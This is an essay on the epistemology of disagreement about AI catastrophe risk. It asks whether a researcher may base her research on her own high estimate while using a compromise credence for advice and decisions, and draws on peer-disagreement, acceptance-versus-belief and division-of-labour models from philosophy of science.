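# Research convictions and decision credences about AI catastrophe

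## The question and the ideas it needs

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some well-informed people, the concerned camp, put the chance this century at one in five. The sceptical camp, equally well informed, puts it near one in a thousand. Each camp knows the other's arguments, and long discussion has barely moved either of them. Much of what philosophers have written about disagreement between equally capable people favours moving towards the other side. Philosophers have also written about how science progresses, where stubbornness often looks useful. A researcher on AI risk seems to need both pieces of advice at once.

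One such researcher might conclude from the evidence that there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. She then learns that people she considers equally competent, who have studied the same material, put the chance at 0.12%, so her figure is about 167 times theirs. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports these figures as the median answers of two groups that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together in 2023. May she keep basing her research on her own view of the danger, while using a figure between the two when she advises a minister or decides how much to save for old age?

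"AI catastrophe" here means human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting disaster, caused by AI. For the two figures, Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower definition. They counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100. This excludes some outcomes that people fear, such as an AI takeover that leaves a large population alive and an economy running.

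### Credence and belief

A figure such as 20% expresses a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Jackson writes in *The relationship between belief and credence* that to believe a claim is to regard it as true. Belief is coarser than credence because, on the usual scheme, a person can only believe a claim, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but with credences of about 0.9999 and 0.9. Belief also responds to evidence, and people cannot normally choose it, for example by deciding to believe that the sceptics are right because agreeing with them would be convenient.

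The researcher in the example puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, so she thinks it probably won't happen. But she may well believe a set of claims behind that number, such as that companies will build machines far more capable than people and that the methods for controlling them will arrive too late. These claims are her working conviction, and they shape her view of which experiments are worth running much more than the number does. Her action-guiding credence is the probability she uses when choosing what to do or recommend.

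Whether conviction and credence can diverge depends partly on what belief is. Some philosophers hold that belief is just credence above some threshold, often between 0.5 and 1. If so, a researcher whose credence in those underlying claims drops below the threshold no longer believes them, and her conviction must be something other than belief. Two old puzzles are problems for this view, at least as a rule about what people ought to believe. In the first, someone holding one ticket in a fair lottery of 100 should be 99% confident that it will lose. If that is enough for belief, she should believe the same of every ticket, even though she knows that one will win. In the second, an author has researched every claim in a long book and believes each of them, but still writes in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. She seems to believe everything in the book while giving a low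 credence to all of it being true. A picture of AI risk is rather like that book, since it combines many claims that each look right to the person who holds it. Jackson describes a position, strong dualism, on which belief and credence are separate attitudes, so a person may believe something to which she gives a low probability.

Another complaint is about using single probabilities here at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only a little from randomness. If a die has a star on one face and might have one on three others, one-sixth is a reasonable answer to how confident one should be of rolling a star, and four-sixths is a reasonable answer to whether a star could come up. A single number doesn't show this difference. The complaint is fair, and many philosophers already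 let a credence be a range. But a range wide enough to include both 0.12% and 20% would cover the disagreement without resolving it, and would be little help to anyone making a decision.

### Peers and the restaurant bill

Many disagreements give no reason to reconsider a belief. An adult need not rethink geology, for example, because a child thinks Hell is at the centre of the earth. The hard cases involve epistemic peers, whom Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defines as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also describes a looser sense, in which peers are equally likely to get the answer right, so one person's strengths may offset another's. The looser sense suits AI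 risk, where one person may know how engineers train the systems and another may have a better forecasting record.

The example assumes that the sceptics are the researcher's peers. In practice that would be hard to establish, since nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction. Two people are also rarely exactly equal in competence. But if the researcher has no idea whether she or the sceptics are more competent, she should still treat their disagreement much as she would a disagreement between peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unknown competence in the same way.

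Conciliationism is the view that a person should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a similar view: someone with no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in his own must fall back to neutrality. The usual illustration comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. Christensen works out each share in his head and gets $43, while a friend does the same and gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagree she is right as often as he is. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He need not believe that the answer is $44, because he is averaging his confidence in each answer rather than the answers themselves.

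The strictest form of conciliationism, the equal weight view, gives a peer's opinion exactly as much weight as one's own. For two peers, this means averaging their credences. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) gives the example of an agnostic whose credence in the existence of God is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. Both should therefore move to 0.3. The same calculation puts the researcher and a single sceptic at 10.06%. That halves her figure and multiplies the sceptic's by more than eighty, so the sceptic is more likely to want a different way of averaging. Because the view gives weight to each peer rather than to each camp, one researcher facing ten sceptics would end up at about 1.9%.

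Conciliationists say she can't conclude that the sceptics made a mistake just because she thinks the evidence supports 20%, since that uses the disputed reasoning to dismiss the people who dispute it. Any ground for discounting a peer has to be independent of that reasoning. Christensen allows that such grounds sometimes exist. If his friend had announced $450 each, more than the entire bill, he could have stuck to $43, because he would have had a check (no share can exceed the total) far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and good reason to doubt that his friend had used it. Members of either camp may feel that the other camp's figure is as clearly wrong as $450. But they would need to identify a similar check, and on AI risk the considerations that people offer as common sense are mostly part of the dispute.

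The opposing view is steadfastness. Kelly argues that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it unreasonable to keep her belief. The belief would be threatened if the peer had a good reason that she had missed. So if the researcher has in fact read the evidence correctly, she may keep her view. Christensen replies with a larger version of the dinner example. Suppose seventeen people who are brilliant at mental arithmetic agree on $45. Someone with ordinary arithmetic skills who kept full confidence in $43 would be irrational, even if $43 later proved correct. This seems right about arithmetic but is less decisive about AI, where the people who agree may have learned their methods from one another. Still, the example shows that even someone who has reasoned well should not ignore signs that she may have made a mistake.

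It also doesn't settle the matter if both camps reached their views reasonably. In a conversation with Marshall in *Disagreement*, Christensen says he has come to see conciliation as a response to doubts about one's reliability, whatever one thinks of one's rationality. Two weather forecasters may both read the data reasonably and have equally good records on the days when they disagree. If they disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, each has reason to be less sure of their own forecast.

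### Right by her own lights

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, illustrates the reason for modesty with an imaginary philosopher, Jocko. Jocko has strong opinions on many disputed questions, and for each of them he knows of colleagues at least as well qualified who reject it. He believes he has got right what they have got wrong, so he ought to wonder how he managed it. Either he has been extremely lucky or he is exceptionally talented, and it would be immodest to feel confident of either. The researcher and every sceptic who meets her are in Jocko's position.

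People are divided into camps on AI risk, whereas philosophers do not sort themselves into a few large schools. A 2020 survey of the profession suggests that two philosophers picked at random will probably disagree on about half of its 100 questions. Christensen remarks that if there were a couple of big schools, Jocko might think himself lucky or well educated enough to belong to the one that consistently got things right. The AI risk researcher can similarly say that she learned from the right people. But the sceptics can say the same just as sincerely, so this explanation helps her only if she has some independent reason to think her teachers were the right ones.

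### Three policies

She could hold 20% for everything. The problem arises when somebody else bears the consequences. In another of Christensen's cases, two doctors study the same patient. One gives 65% to the diagnosis that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen argues that it would be wrong for the first doctor to grant that his colleague's figure is equally well supported and then prescribe the treatment because 65% is his own figure. A minister who takes advice is in a position somewhat like the patient's.

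She could instead use a compromise estimate for everything, which is consistent and seems to be what conciliationism requires. But a research programme has to start from claims about what AI will do, and a compromise estimate does not supply them. As with the bill, averaging the confidence does not produce an intermediate account; 10% is a mixture of two accounts. Compromising may also harm the field. Christensen himself finds it plausible that knowledge advances best when people explore and defend a variety of answers, and that human psychology makes this easier for those who are very confident. He adds that the usefulness of their confidence would not make it more rational.

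The remaining policy is separation, which means working from the 20% picture and deciding by the compromise. It seems to offer the benefits of both, which is a reason to examine its drawbacks carefully. Anyone who recommends it has to explain what state of mind the researcher's working conviction is. It cannot be her credence, because that has changed. Perhaps it is a kind of belief that can survive a low credence, or a decision to treat certain claims as premises, which philosophers call acceptance. It may also be closer to a perceptual illusion. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to people who have measured them, and the catastrophe picture might still seem right to a researcher who no longer trusts that impression.

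Whether a working conviction is a belief affects what could justify it. Christensen offered Marshall the case of a philosopher who would work harder and make fewer errors if he believed himself to be God's gift to philosophy. The belief would help him greatly, even in discovering truths, but it would still be irrational because these benefits are not evidence that it is true. A working conviction held for its usefulness could be irrational for the same reason if it is a belief, but if it is some other kind of commitment, usefulness may be the right kind of reason for holding it.

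It is also unclear whether a person can keep research convictions and decision credences apart. Christensen, who has defended conciliationism for years against excellent philosophers, jokingly admitted to Marshall that he suspects he is a bit more confident in it than it permits. One person's joke is weak evidence, but a researcher who spends her working week building the case for danger could easily let her conviction influence the probability she gives a minister.

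Separation might be defensible in one part of her life and not in another. Choosing research, advising governments and arranging her own affairs differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A misguided research project wastes some years and money, while other people try other ideas. Bad advice to a government affects a whole population, including those who side with the sceptics. Mistakes about savings and career plans mostly affect her and her family. But all three involve acting, so a slogan like "conviction for thinking, compromise for acting" does not distinguish them. She can suspend judgement about what to believe, but putting off an action means choosing not to take it for now, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a doctor torn between surgery and medication. This is as true of picking a research topic as of signing a policy memo, so a defender of separation has to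 explain why the 20% picture may guide the first and not the second.

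## Acceptance without belief, 1977 to 1992

Philosophers of science faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the established one, because nobody has had time to test it or work out its details. If scientists use only the best-supported theory, no new theory will get the work it needs to catch up. Paul Feyerabend raised this difficulty, and Larry Laudan answered it in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Laudan thought that deciding whether to work on a theory and deciding whether to rely on it called for different standards.

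### Working on a theory and relying on it

In what Laudan called the context of acceptance, scientists choose one of several competing theories to treat "as if it were true". *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) gives the examples of designing a measuring device and judging whether a drug is safe enough to give a trial volunteer. In the context of pursuit, scientists choose what to investigate or develop, and often choose a theory that is, in Laudan's words, "less worthy of belief" than its rivals.

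Laudan gave a rule for each context. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance. They may always pursue a research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions and methods) that is solving problems faster than its rivals. Suppose one tradition has solved a hundred equally important problems over a century and now solves one a year, while a newcomer has solved ten and now solves four a year. A scientist should rely on the old tradition but may work on the new one. Neither rule requires scientists to decide whether a theory is true or even probable, because for Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, a theory solves a problem when, together with the starting conditions, it entails a description of whatever was puzzling.

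The pursuit rule is hard to use. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised it with the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing in mind. Fischer finds it hardly any help in choosing between new theories, because it doesn't explain how to measure a rate of progress or how to weigh one problem against another. It is also hard to apply to AI risk because the event that the camps chiefly disagree about has not happened, so neither can count it as a solved problem. They could still compare their records on smaller predictions about how AI systems behave.

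Pursuing a hypothesis also requires very little commitment. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) starts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition, in which someone who pursues a hypothesis states it precisely, applies it to new areas, and draws out and tests its consequences, without taking a view on whether it is probable. Arguments too weak to establish a theory, such as analogies and rules of thumb, may still justify working on it. Rival theories can be worth pursuing at the same time, which raises the question of how a field should divide its labour.

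The researcher can therefore pursue the catastrophe picture whatever credence she gives it, and so could a sceptic. But much of her work does more than test the picture. She uses it as a premise when she assumes that methods for controlling AI will arrive too late and asks what companies should build in the meantime. She will also turn down projects that make sense only if the sceptics are right. Achinstein's definition doesn't cover these ways of relying on the picture.

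Laudan's notion of acceptance comes closer, and he had already separated it from belief. He wrote that scientists often accept theories long before the evidence warrants believing them, "if such a time ever comes". Still, his scheme does not support the separation policy as it stands. Advising a minister looks more like giving a volunteer a drug than like choosing a research topic, so it falls under acceptance. Acceptance means picking the theory with the best record and treating it as true. An adviser who did this would give the minister one camp's view, without a figure of 10%.

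### Believing the observable part

Bas van Fraassen's account of acceptance still requires some belief. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he opposed scientific realists, who hold that accepting a theory involves believing that it is true. On his view, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it says about observable things and events is true. That is still a lot to believe, since it covers observable events that nobody ever observes. It doesn't cover electrons, because van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people can perceive it without instruments. A physicist can therefore accept atomic theory and use it every day while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

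Accepting a theory also involves a commitment. No theory is ever complete, so a scientist who accepts one joins a research programme. Van Fraassen, in a passage quoted in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, describes a commitment to confront any future phenomena with the theory's own concepts. A commitment is neither true nor false, though the scientist who makes it is confident that events will vindicate it. This describes a working conviction well, and it resembles what Will Fleisher has since called endorsement, a researcher's lasting commitment to a theory she need not believe.

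The belief that van Fraassen requires for acceptance suits the researcher much less well. She could stay agnostic about whether an AI system has goals, which may be as unobservable as electrons. But the collapse of the world economy would be observable, and a theory that predicts it is empirically adequate only if it happens. To accept the catastrophe picture in van Fraassen's sense, she would have to believe the predictions that the sceptics reject.

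### Choosing one's premises

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, defined acceptance so that it does not require belief, first in a 1989 paper and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Dellsén quotes his definitions in *Reconstructed Empiricism*. To believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one is thinking about the matter. To accept it is to have a policy of including it among one's premises "for deciding what to do or think in a particular context", whether or not it feels true. In Dellsén's illustration, a defence attorney may feel strongly that her client is guilty and still treat his innocence as given throughout her legal work. She can decide to do this, though she probably could not decide to feel that he is innocent.

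Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, borrows the distinction but thinks belief involves more than a feeling. People who believe something also tend to say so when asked, reason from it, act on it and be surprised if it turns out false. Someone who accepts a claim has these tendencies too, perhaps more hesitantly, and lacks only the feeling. One of his examples is a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and favours it, but is too impressed by the opposing arguments to be sure. She still announces free will as her position, defends it against objections and draws consequences from it. Many people who write about AI risk could probably describe their own work this way.

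Alston's philosopher accepts the position that the arguments seem to her to favour, and Alston says that she could not accept just anything, for example that human beings are unconscious automata. The researcher's position is more awkward than the philosopher's, because once she has compromised with a sceptic she gives the catastrophe picture only about 10%. The attorney is a better model for her. But the attorney has a professional duty to treat her client as innocent, and she works in a court where someone else has a duty to argue the opposite. The researcher would need a comparable reason for arguing one side.

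Cohen's definition doesn't specify where she should use her premises either, because it covers deciding what to do as well as what to think. She could adopt a policy of assuming, when she plans experiments, that control methods will arrive too late, and she could just as easily adopt it when she drafts advice for the minister.

### The builder's budget

Bratman was more interested in planning and action than in science. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and refuse to accept it in another where it is also relevant. He distinguishes accepting a claim from merely supposing it or pretending it is true.

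His main example is a construction project. The owner has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages, and isn't sure of having enough money. Each contractor can give only a range of likely costs. To be safe, the owner assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the range, and checks the total against the money available. If somebody offered a prize for the closest guess at the actual total, the owner would name a different figure, without having changed any belief about the costs.

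Paglieri lists the five kinds of pressure Bratman had in mind. People may accept something to simplify their reasoning, to avoid the far worse of two mistakes (as in the building case), to cooperate with others, because of a special relationship, or to be able to plan at all. Bratman's example of a special relationship is a close friend accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. Loyalty may make it reasonable to take the friend's innocence for granted when choosing dinner guests, but not when sitting on the jury. His example of the need to plan is a soldier who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to make it.

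Several of these pressures apply to research. A researcher designing an experiment has to assume something about what future AI systems will be like, much as the soldier has to assume that he will be alive. A team works better from shared premises, and nobody can consider every possibility at once. So the researcher has practical reasons to take the catastrophe picture for granted at work, whatever odds she would give it in a bet.

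Bratman, however, devised his notion of acceptance to explain planning and action, not research. *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (Bratman 1999, a reprint of the essay) starts from the standard idea that people act on their desires and intentions in light of their beliefs, and questions the role this gives to belief. Bratman approaches the problem through his own theory of planning, in which people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details as they go. Some of what they take for granted as they plan is accepted. The owner accepts the high costs in order to act, but uses a best estimate for the bet.

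In AI policy, the building example could reverse the researcher's two roles. A minister who fears an irreversible disaster far more than a wasted budget may decide to plan as though the disaster were coming, just as the owner plans for the highest bills. The compromise estimate would then be for forecasting tournaments and academic papers. The sceptics would object, with some justification, that planning for the worst is expensive too. Officials could also count the same harm twice. If they multiply the cost of a catastrophe by a 10% probability, their calculation already accounts for how bad it would be, so they should not also assume that it will happen. The owner avoids this mistake by using the cautious assumption instead of the calculation.

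A person can even accept a probability. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) describes Amy, who has learned from a well-informed mathematician that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. She can't tell whether the claim is true, so she is about 50% confident that the package arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles the question one way or the other, so it can't support delivery to a degree of 50%. Lennertz suggests that Amy accepts a probability of 50%, in Bratman's sense, and lets it guide her without believing it. The researcher might treat 10.06% in the same way. She may think that the evidence, correctly read, supports either about 20% or close to zero, and give the minister a figure in between because she can't tell which. She would then be relying on acceptance when she gives advice, while her research might rest on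 what she actually believes.

### Five differences from belief

Cohen used "belief" for a state that comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, so his term covers some of what the usual scheme separates out as credence. The table follows his usage.

| | Belief | Cohen's acceptance | Bratman's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | People cannot normally choose it | A person adopts it as a policy | A person can decide to take a claim for granted |
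| Degrees | Ranges from an inkling to certainty | All or nothing | All or nothing within a context, in his examples |
| Dependence on context | Stays the same from one context to another | Applies to a particular context | Varies with the context, which is its main difference from belief |
| Sensitivity to evidence | Responds to evidence | May rest on other reasons, such as a duty to a client | May rest on practical pressures, such as the cost of a mistake |
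| Closure under deduction | Not required | Extends to whatever the person sees to follow | Holds within a context, judging by the building example |

What a person accepts should still depend on evidence. The owner's assumption about the bills comes from the contractors' estimates, and it should change if a contractor sends a new one. But evidence alone doesn't give the owner a reason to use the top of the range instead of the middle. In the same way, new findings about AI systems should alter the details of the researcher's picture, even if she adopted it for practical reasons.

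Closure under deduction means that anyone who holds a set of claims also holds whatever follows from them. The owner who assumes the highest price from every contractor must also assume the highest total. Belief doesn't seem to work this way, as the example of the author who expects a mistake somewhere in her own book suggested. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén supposes that a person may believe anything to which she gives a credence above 0.9, and that she gives 0.94 to each of two independent claims. She may believe each claim, but the probability that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, so she may not believe the two together. Dellsén concludes that closure is a requirement on acceptance instead, at least when people are trying to understand something. He quotes Jonathan Roorda's comparison between a gambler, whose bets nobody expects to be consistent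 with one another, and a storyteller, who must not contradict what follows from the story so far.

The researcher works from a story about how a catastrophe would happen, but she states its probability as if she were betting on it. Suppose her story consists of five independent claims that together imply a catastrophe, and she gives each a probability of 72.5%. The chance that all five are true is 0.725⁵, or about 20%. If she lowers that figure to 10.06% by reducing each claim's probability equally, each falls to about 63%. She still thinks each claim is more likely to be true than false, even though she thinks the whole story is about nine times as likely to be wrong as right.

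If she instead accepts the five claims, closure commits her to accepting that AI will cause a catastrophe, with no percentage attached. This is harmless as long as she uses the premise only to work out what would happen and which experiments would matter. If she took the same premise to the minister, she would be arguing from a certainty she did not have even before she met the sceptics.

### Does acceptance collapse into belief?

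Simon Blackburn, Sam Mitchell and Paul Horwich objected to van Fraassen that accepting a claim is no different from believing it. In Dellsén's simplified version of the objection, to believe a claim is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and to accept it is to be disposed to behave in the same ways. A physicist who uses atomic theory to predict and explain, and who builds on it, does everything that a believer does. If the objection is right, the separation policy is incoherent, because a researcher following it would have to go on believing at work what she has stopped believing when she gives advice.

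Maher (1990), in *Acceptance without Belief*, replies that van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, which is another name for credence. The dispute is then about whether accepting a theory requires giving it a high probability, and Maher argues that it does not. He goes further than van Fraassen by denying that a scientist who accepts a theory must even think it probably right about observable things. This helps the researcher, since the observable part of her picture caused trouble earlier. However, Maher's reply works best if belief and high credence go together. Strong dualism allows one without the other, so a credence of 10% would not show that the researcher had stopped believing her picture.

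Dellsén relies on Cohen's definitions instead. He imagines Alyssa, a deeply religious evolutionary biologist who uses the theory of natural selection in her explanations and predictions but can't bring herself to believe any of it. In everyday conversation outside the laboratory, a colleague who believes that the theory gets the observable facts right will normally say that its predictions are correct, but Alyssa won't. Acceptance and belief also begin differently. Someone can decide to use a theory, as they might decide to become a vegetarian, but making themselves feel that it is right takes a special effort that most people can't manage most of the time. This seems a good answer to the objection as long as the person behaves differently in different places. A researcher who talked about catastrophe in the same way at work, at home and at the ministry would be hard to tell apart from a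 believer.

The reply also conflicts with van Fraassen's view, because if Alyssa can accept a theory without believing any part of it, then acceptance does not involve even the limited belief that he required. Dellsén therefore treats the link between acceptance and belief as a norm. A realist can say that scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its truth, and an empiricist can say that they should accept it only if the evidence supports its claims about observable things.

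Both norms count against the researcher, because a catastrophe is observable and, even on her original reading, the evidence made the whole picture only 20% likely. She could respond by accepting her picture for designing experiments but not for forecasting. Dellsén's norms concern full acceptance, which means treating a theory as given for all scientific purposes, but people also accept theories for only some purposes. For example, they use Newtonian mechanics for basic calculations but not for a star's parallax (its apparent shift as the earth moves). She could also argue that other reasons outweigh the norms, which Dellsén allows, but she would have to say what those reasons are.

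Paglieri objects instead that acceptance in Bratman's sense is only a label for a combination of ordinary beliefs and goals. On his account, the owner thinks the highest bills are unlikely but possible, knows they would be ruinous and wants to avoid ruin. The accused man's friend wants to be loyal at dinner and accurate on the jury, and may hold the same opinion about his guilt in both places. The researcher could be described in the same way. She gives the catastrophe picture 10%, thinks studying it would be very valuable if it were right, and wants to do valuable work. This makes the separation policy less mysterious and suggests that she may not need a special state of mind to follow it, although it doesn't show whether she could keep up her enthusiasm.

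Paglieri would use the word "acceptance" only for a conditional disposition, a readiness to act on a claim whenever certain circumstances hold. The researcher's state of mind need not change when she goes from doing research to advising a minister, because she is disposed throughout to reason from the catastrophe picture if she is doing research. Bratman usually leaves the condition implicit in his examples or calls it "context". The researcher has to state and defend it, because "if I am doing research" is no more obviously the right condition than "if I am advising a minister".

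## Why a field needs people working on theories they doubt, 1990 to 2013

A possible defence of the condition "if I am doing research" is that research is a group activity. A scientific field can work on several theories at once, whereas a minister has to settle on one policy. The field may learn more if some of its members work on a theory that none of them thinks likely.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with an episode from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 the theory had been abandoned. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence made it 51% likely, against 49% for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist had worked on the likelier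 theory, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to the new chemistry as soon as they heard the result. Each would have acted reasonably, but a monarch who ruled over the chemists and wanted them to find the truth would have kept some of them on each theory throughout.

Kitcher thinks a field can also benefit from a minority when the evidence is much more one-sided. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and they turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s, and although he was wrong, Kitcher sees some value in his stubbornness too, because it gave the theory every chance to succeed.

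Laudan's distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory would let all the chemists believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursued the other. Kitcher objects that this gives no particular chemist a reason to pursue the weaker one. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself should also pursue the likelier theory, because developing a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. She has a reason to pursue the weaker theory only if she wants the field as a whole to find the truth and enough of her colleagues are already working on the stronger one. The researcher on AI risk could give this reason for working from the catastrophe picture, but then her choice of work would depend on what everyone else is doing.

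### Ten researchers and two theories

Michael Strevens took up Kitcher's problem in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Fleisher explains the model in *Rational Endorsement* and builds it into his own theory of commitment. Each project has a success function, which gives the probability that the project will get to the truth if n people work on it. The function is s1(n) for theory A and s2(n) for theory B. If n of the field's N researchers work on theory A and the rest work on theory B, the field should choose the n that maximizes s1(n) + s2(N − n). Adding the two probabilities is valid if at most one project can succeed, which Kitcher assumes for simplicity.

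Suppose there are ten researchers, and all of them correctly give A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%. If a theory is true, one person has a 30% chance of establishing it, and each further person removes 30% of whatever chance of failure remains. So n people working on a true theory fail with probability 0.7^n, and the success functions are:

s1(n) = 0.8(1 − 0.7^n)

s2(n) = 0.2(1 − 0.7^n)

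| Working on A | Working on B | Chance of success from A | Chance of success from B | Total (before rounding the parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.777 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.060 | 0.828 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.754 | 0.102 | 0.856 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.734 | 0.131 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.706 | 0.152 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.666 | 0.166 | 0.832 |

If everyone works on A, the field's chance of success can't exceed 80%, because A has a 20% chance of being false. Moving three people to B lowers the chance of success through A by about 4 percentage points and adds 13 through B. So three people should work on B, even though nobody in the field thinks it is the better theory.

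Strevens considers how much one more person adds to a project. If n people are already working on it, the next person's marginal contribution is m(n) = s(n + 1) − s(n), the increase in the project's chance of success. The first person on A adds 24 percentage points and the second adds 16.8, but the fifth would add only 5.8, slightly less than the 6 that the first person on B adds. If the ten people joined one at a time and each chose the project where they would add most, the fifth, seventh and ninth to join would choose B, which again puts seven people on A and three on B.

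Kitcher had already derived a formula for success functions of this shape, which he writes as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either project, and so:

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

In the example k is about 0.357, because e^(−0.357) is about 0.7. The formula gives n = 6.94, or seven people on A. By the same formula, dividing the field is worthwhile whenever ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN. This is more likely when there are many researchers, when extra people quickly raise a project's chance of success, or when the theories' chances are fairly close.

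Suppose B is the catastrophe picture. If all ten researchers adopted the compromise estimate of about 10%, the best split would put two of them on B. At the sceptics' 0.12%, a field of ten should put no one on B, but a field of twenty should put one person on it. On these assumptions, the researcher could halve her credence and still have a good reason to keep her topic. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on an invented 30% and on treating the two discoveries as equally valuable.

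Dividing a field between methods isn't always best, because some methods achieve little until enough people use them. Kitcher finds that if the better method needs at least as many people as the field has to give its full benefit, everyone should use it.

Dividing researchers between two theories can also be worse than putting them all on the likelier one. Kitcher compares the two choices. Putting everyone on the likelier theory gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false. Keeping both theories going until one overcomes its problems gains a smaller amount, u2, if the research settles the question, which happens with probability p when both theories have enough people. If the likelier theory has probability q1 and the other has probability q2, dividing is better when p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1. At 80% and 20%, with p at 0.9, u2 has to be more than two-thirds of u1. Kitcher had two nearly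 equal theories in mind, and the condition becomes harder to meet as the probabilities move further apart.

### Getting three people to switch

The calculation gives no particular three people a reason to work on B. Kitcher suggests that less noble motives might lead some people to do so. In his example, scientists care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful project has an equal chance of getting it. As a project becomes crowded, each member's chance falls, so some of them may do better by leaving. Under suitable conditions, the scientists end up divided roughly in proportion to the two projects' prospects, which is close to the best split when those prospects are similar.

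The ten researchers don't meet those conditions. With all ten on A, each has a 7.8% chance of the prize. Anyone who left to work on B alone would have a 6% chance, so nobody leaves. The field would need at least fourteen researchers before the first one gained by switching. Kitcher adds in a footnote that the weaker project's prospects must not be too small. He also points out that when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, a laboratory director who can move a whole team may succeed where one researcher switching alone would fail.

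Strevens considers rewarding people for their marginal contribution instead. The tenth person on A adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of success but would add 6 on B, so she has a strong reason to move. Strevens uses this kind of reasoning to explain the priority rule, by which scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that the rule suits research because later successes at the same task bring society little extra benefit. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Romero objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. The objection has some force, because repeating a discovery is quite valuable if the original may be wrong.

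Prizes also require a success that people can recognise. A chemist can win one for working out the structure of a molecule, but it is hard to say what would establish, before 2100, that AI will not cause a catastrophe by then.

### Slow news and stubborn doctors

Kitcher and Strevens mostly assume that everyone agrees on the odds. In Kevin Zollman's models, scientists start with different opinions and risk agreeing too soon. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) reports that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it learns more slowly.

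*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the set-up with two drugs. Doctors know that the old drug works half the time. They think the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the true figure is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she prefers. She then updates her credence on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and chooses again. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce useful information, because everybody already knows how well the old one works.

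If the new drug does badly in an early round and everybody hears about it, all the doctors may go back to the old drug. Nobody is then collecting the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep prescribing the new drug for long enough to show that it works. With ten doctors, this raises the chance of settling on the better drug from about 89% to 97%. Zollman later got a similar benefit by giving the doctors more extreme opinions at the start, so that early results hardly changed their minds. But the disagreement has to end eventually, and doctors who are both very stubborn and poorly connected may fail to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

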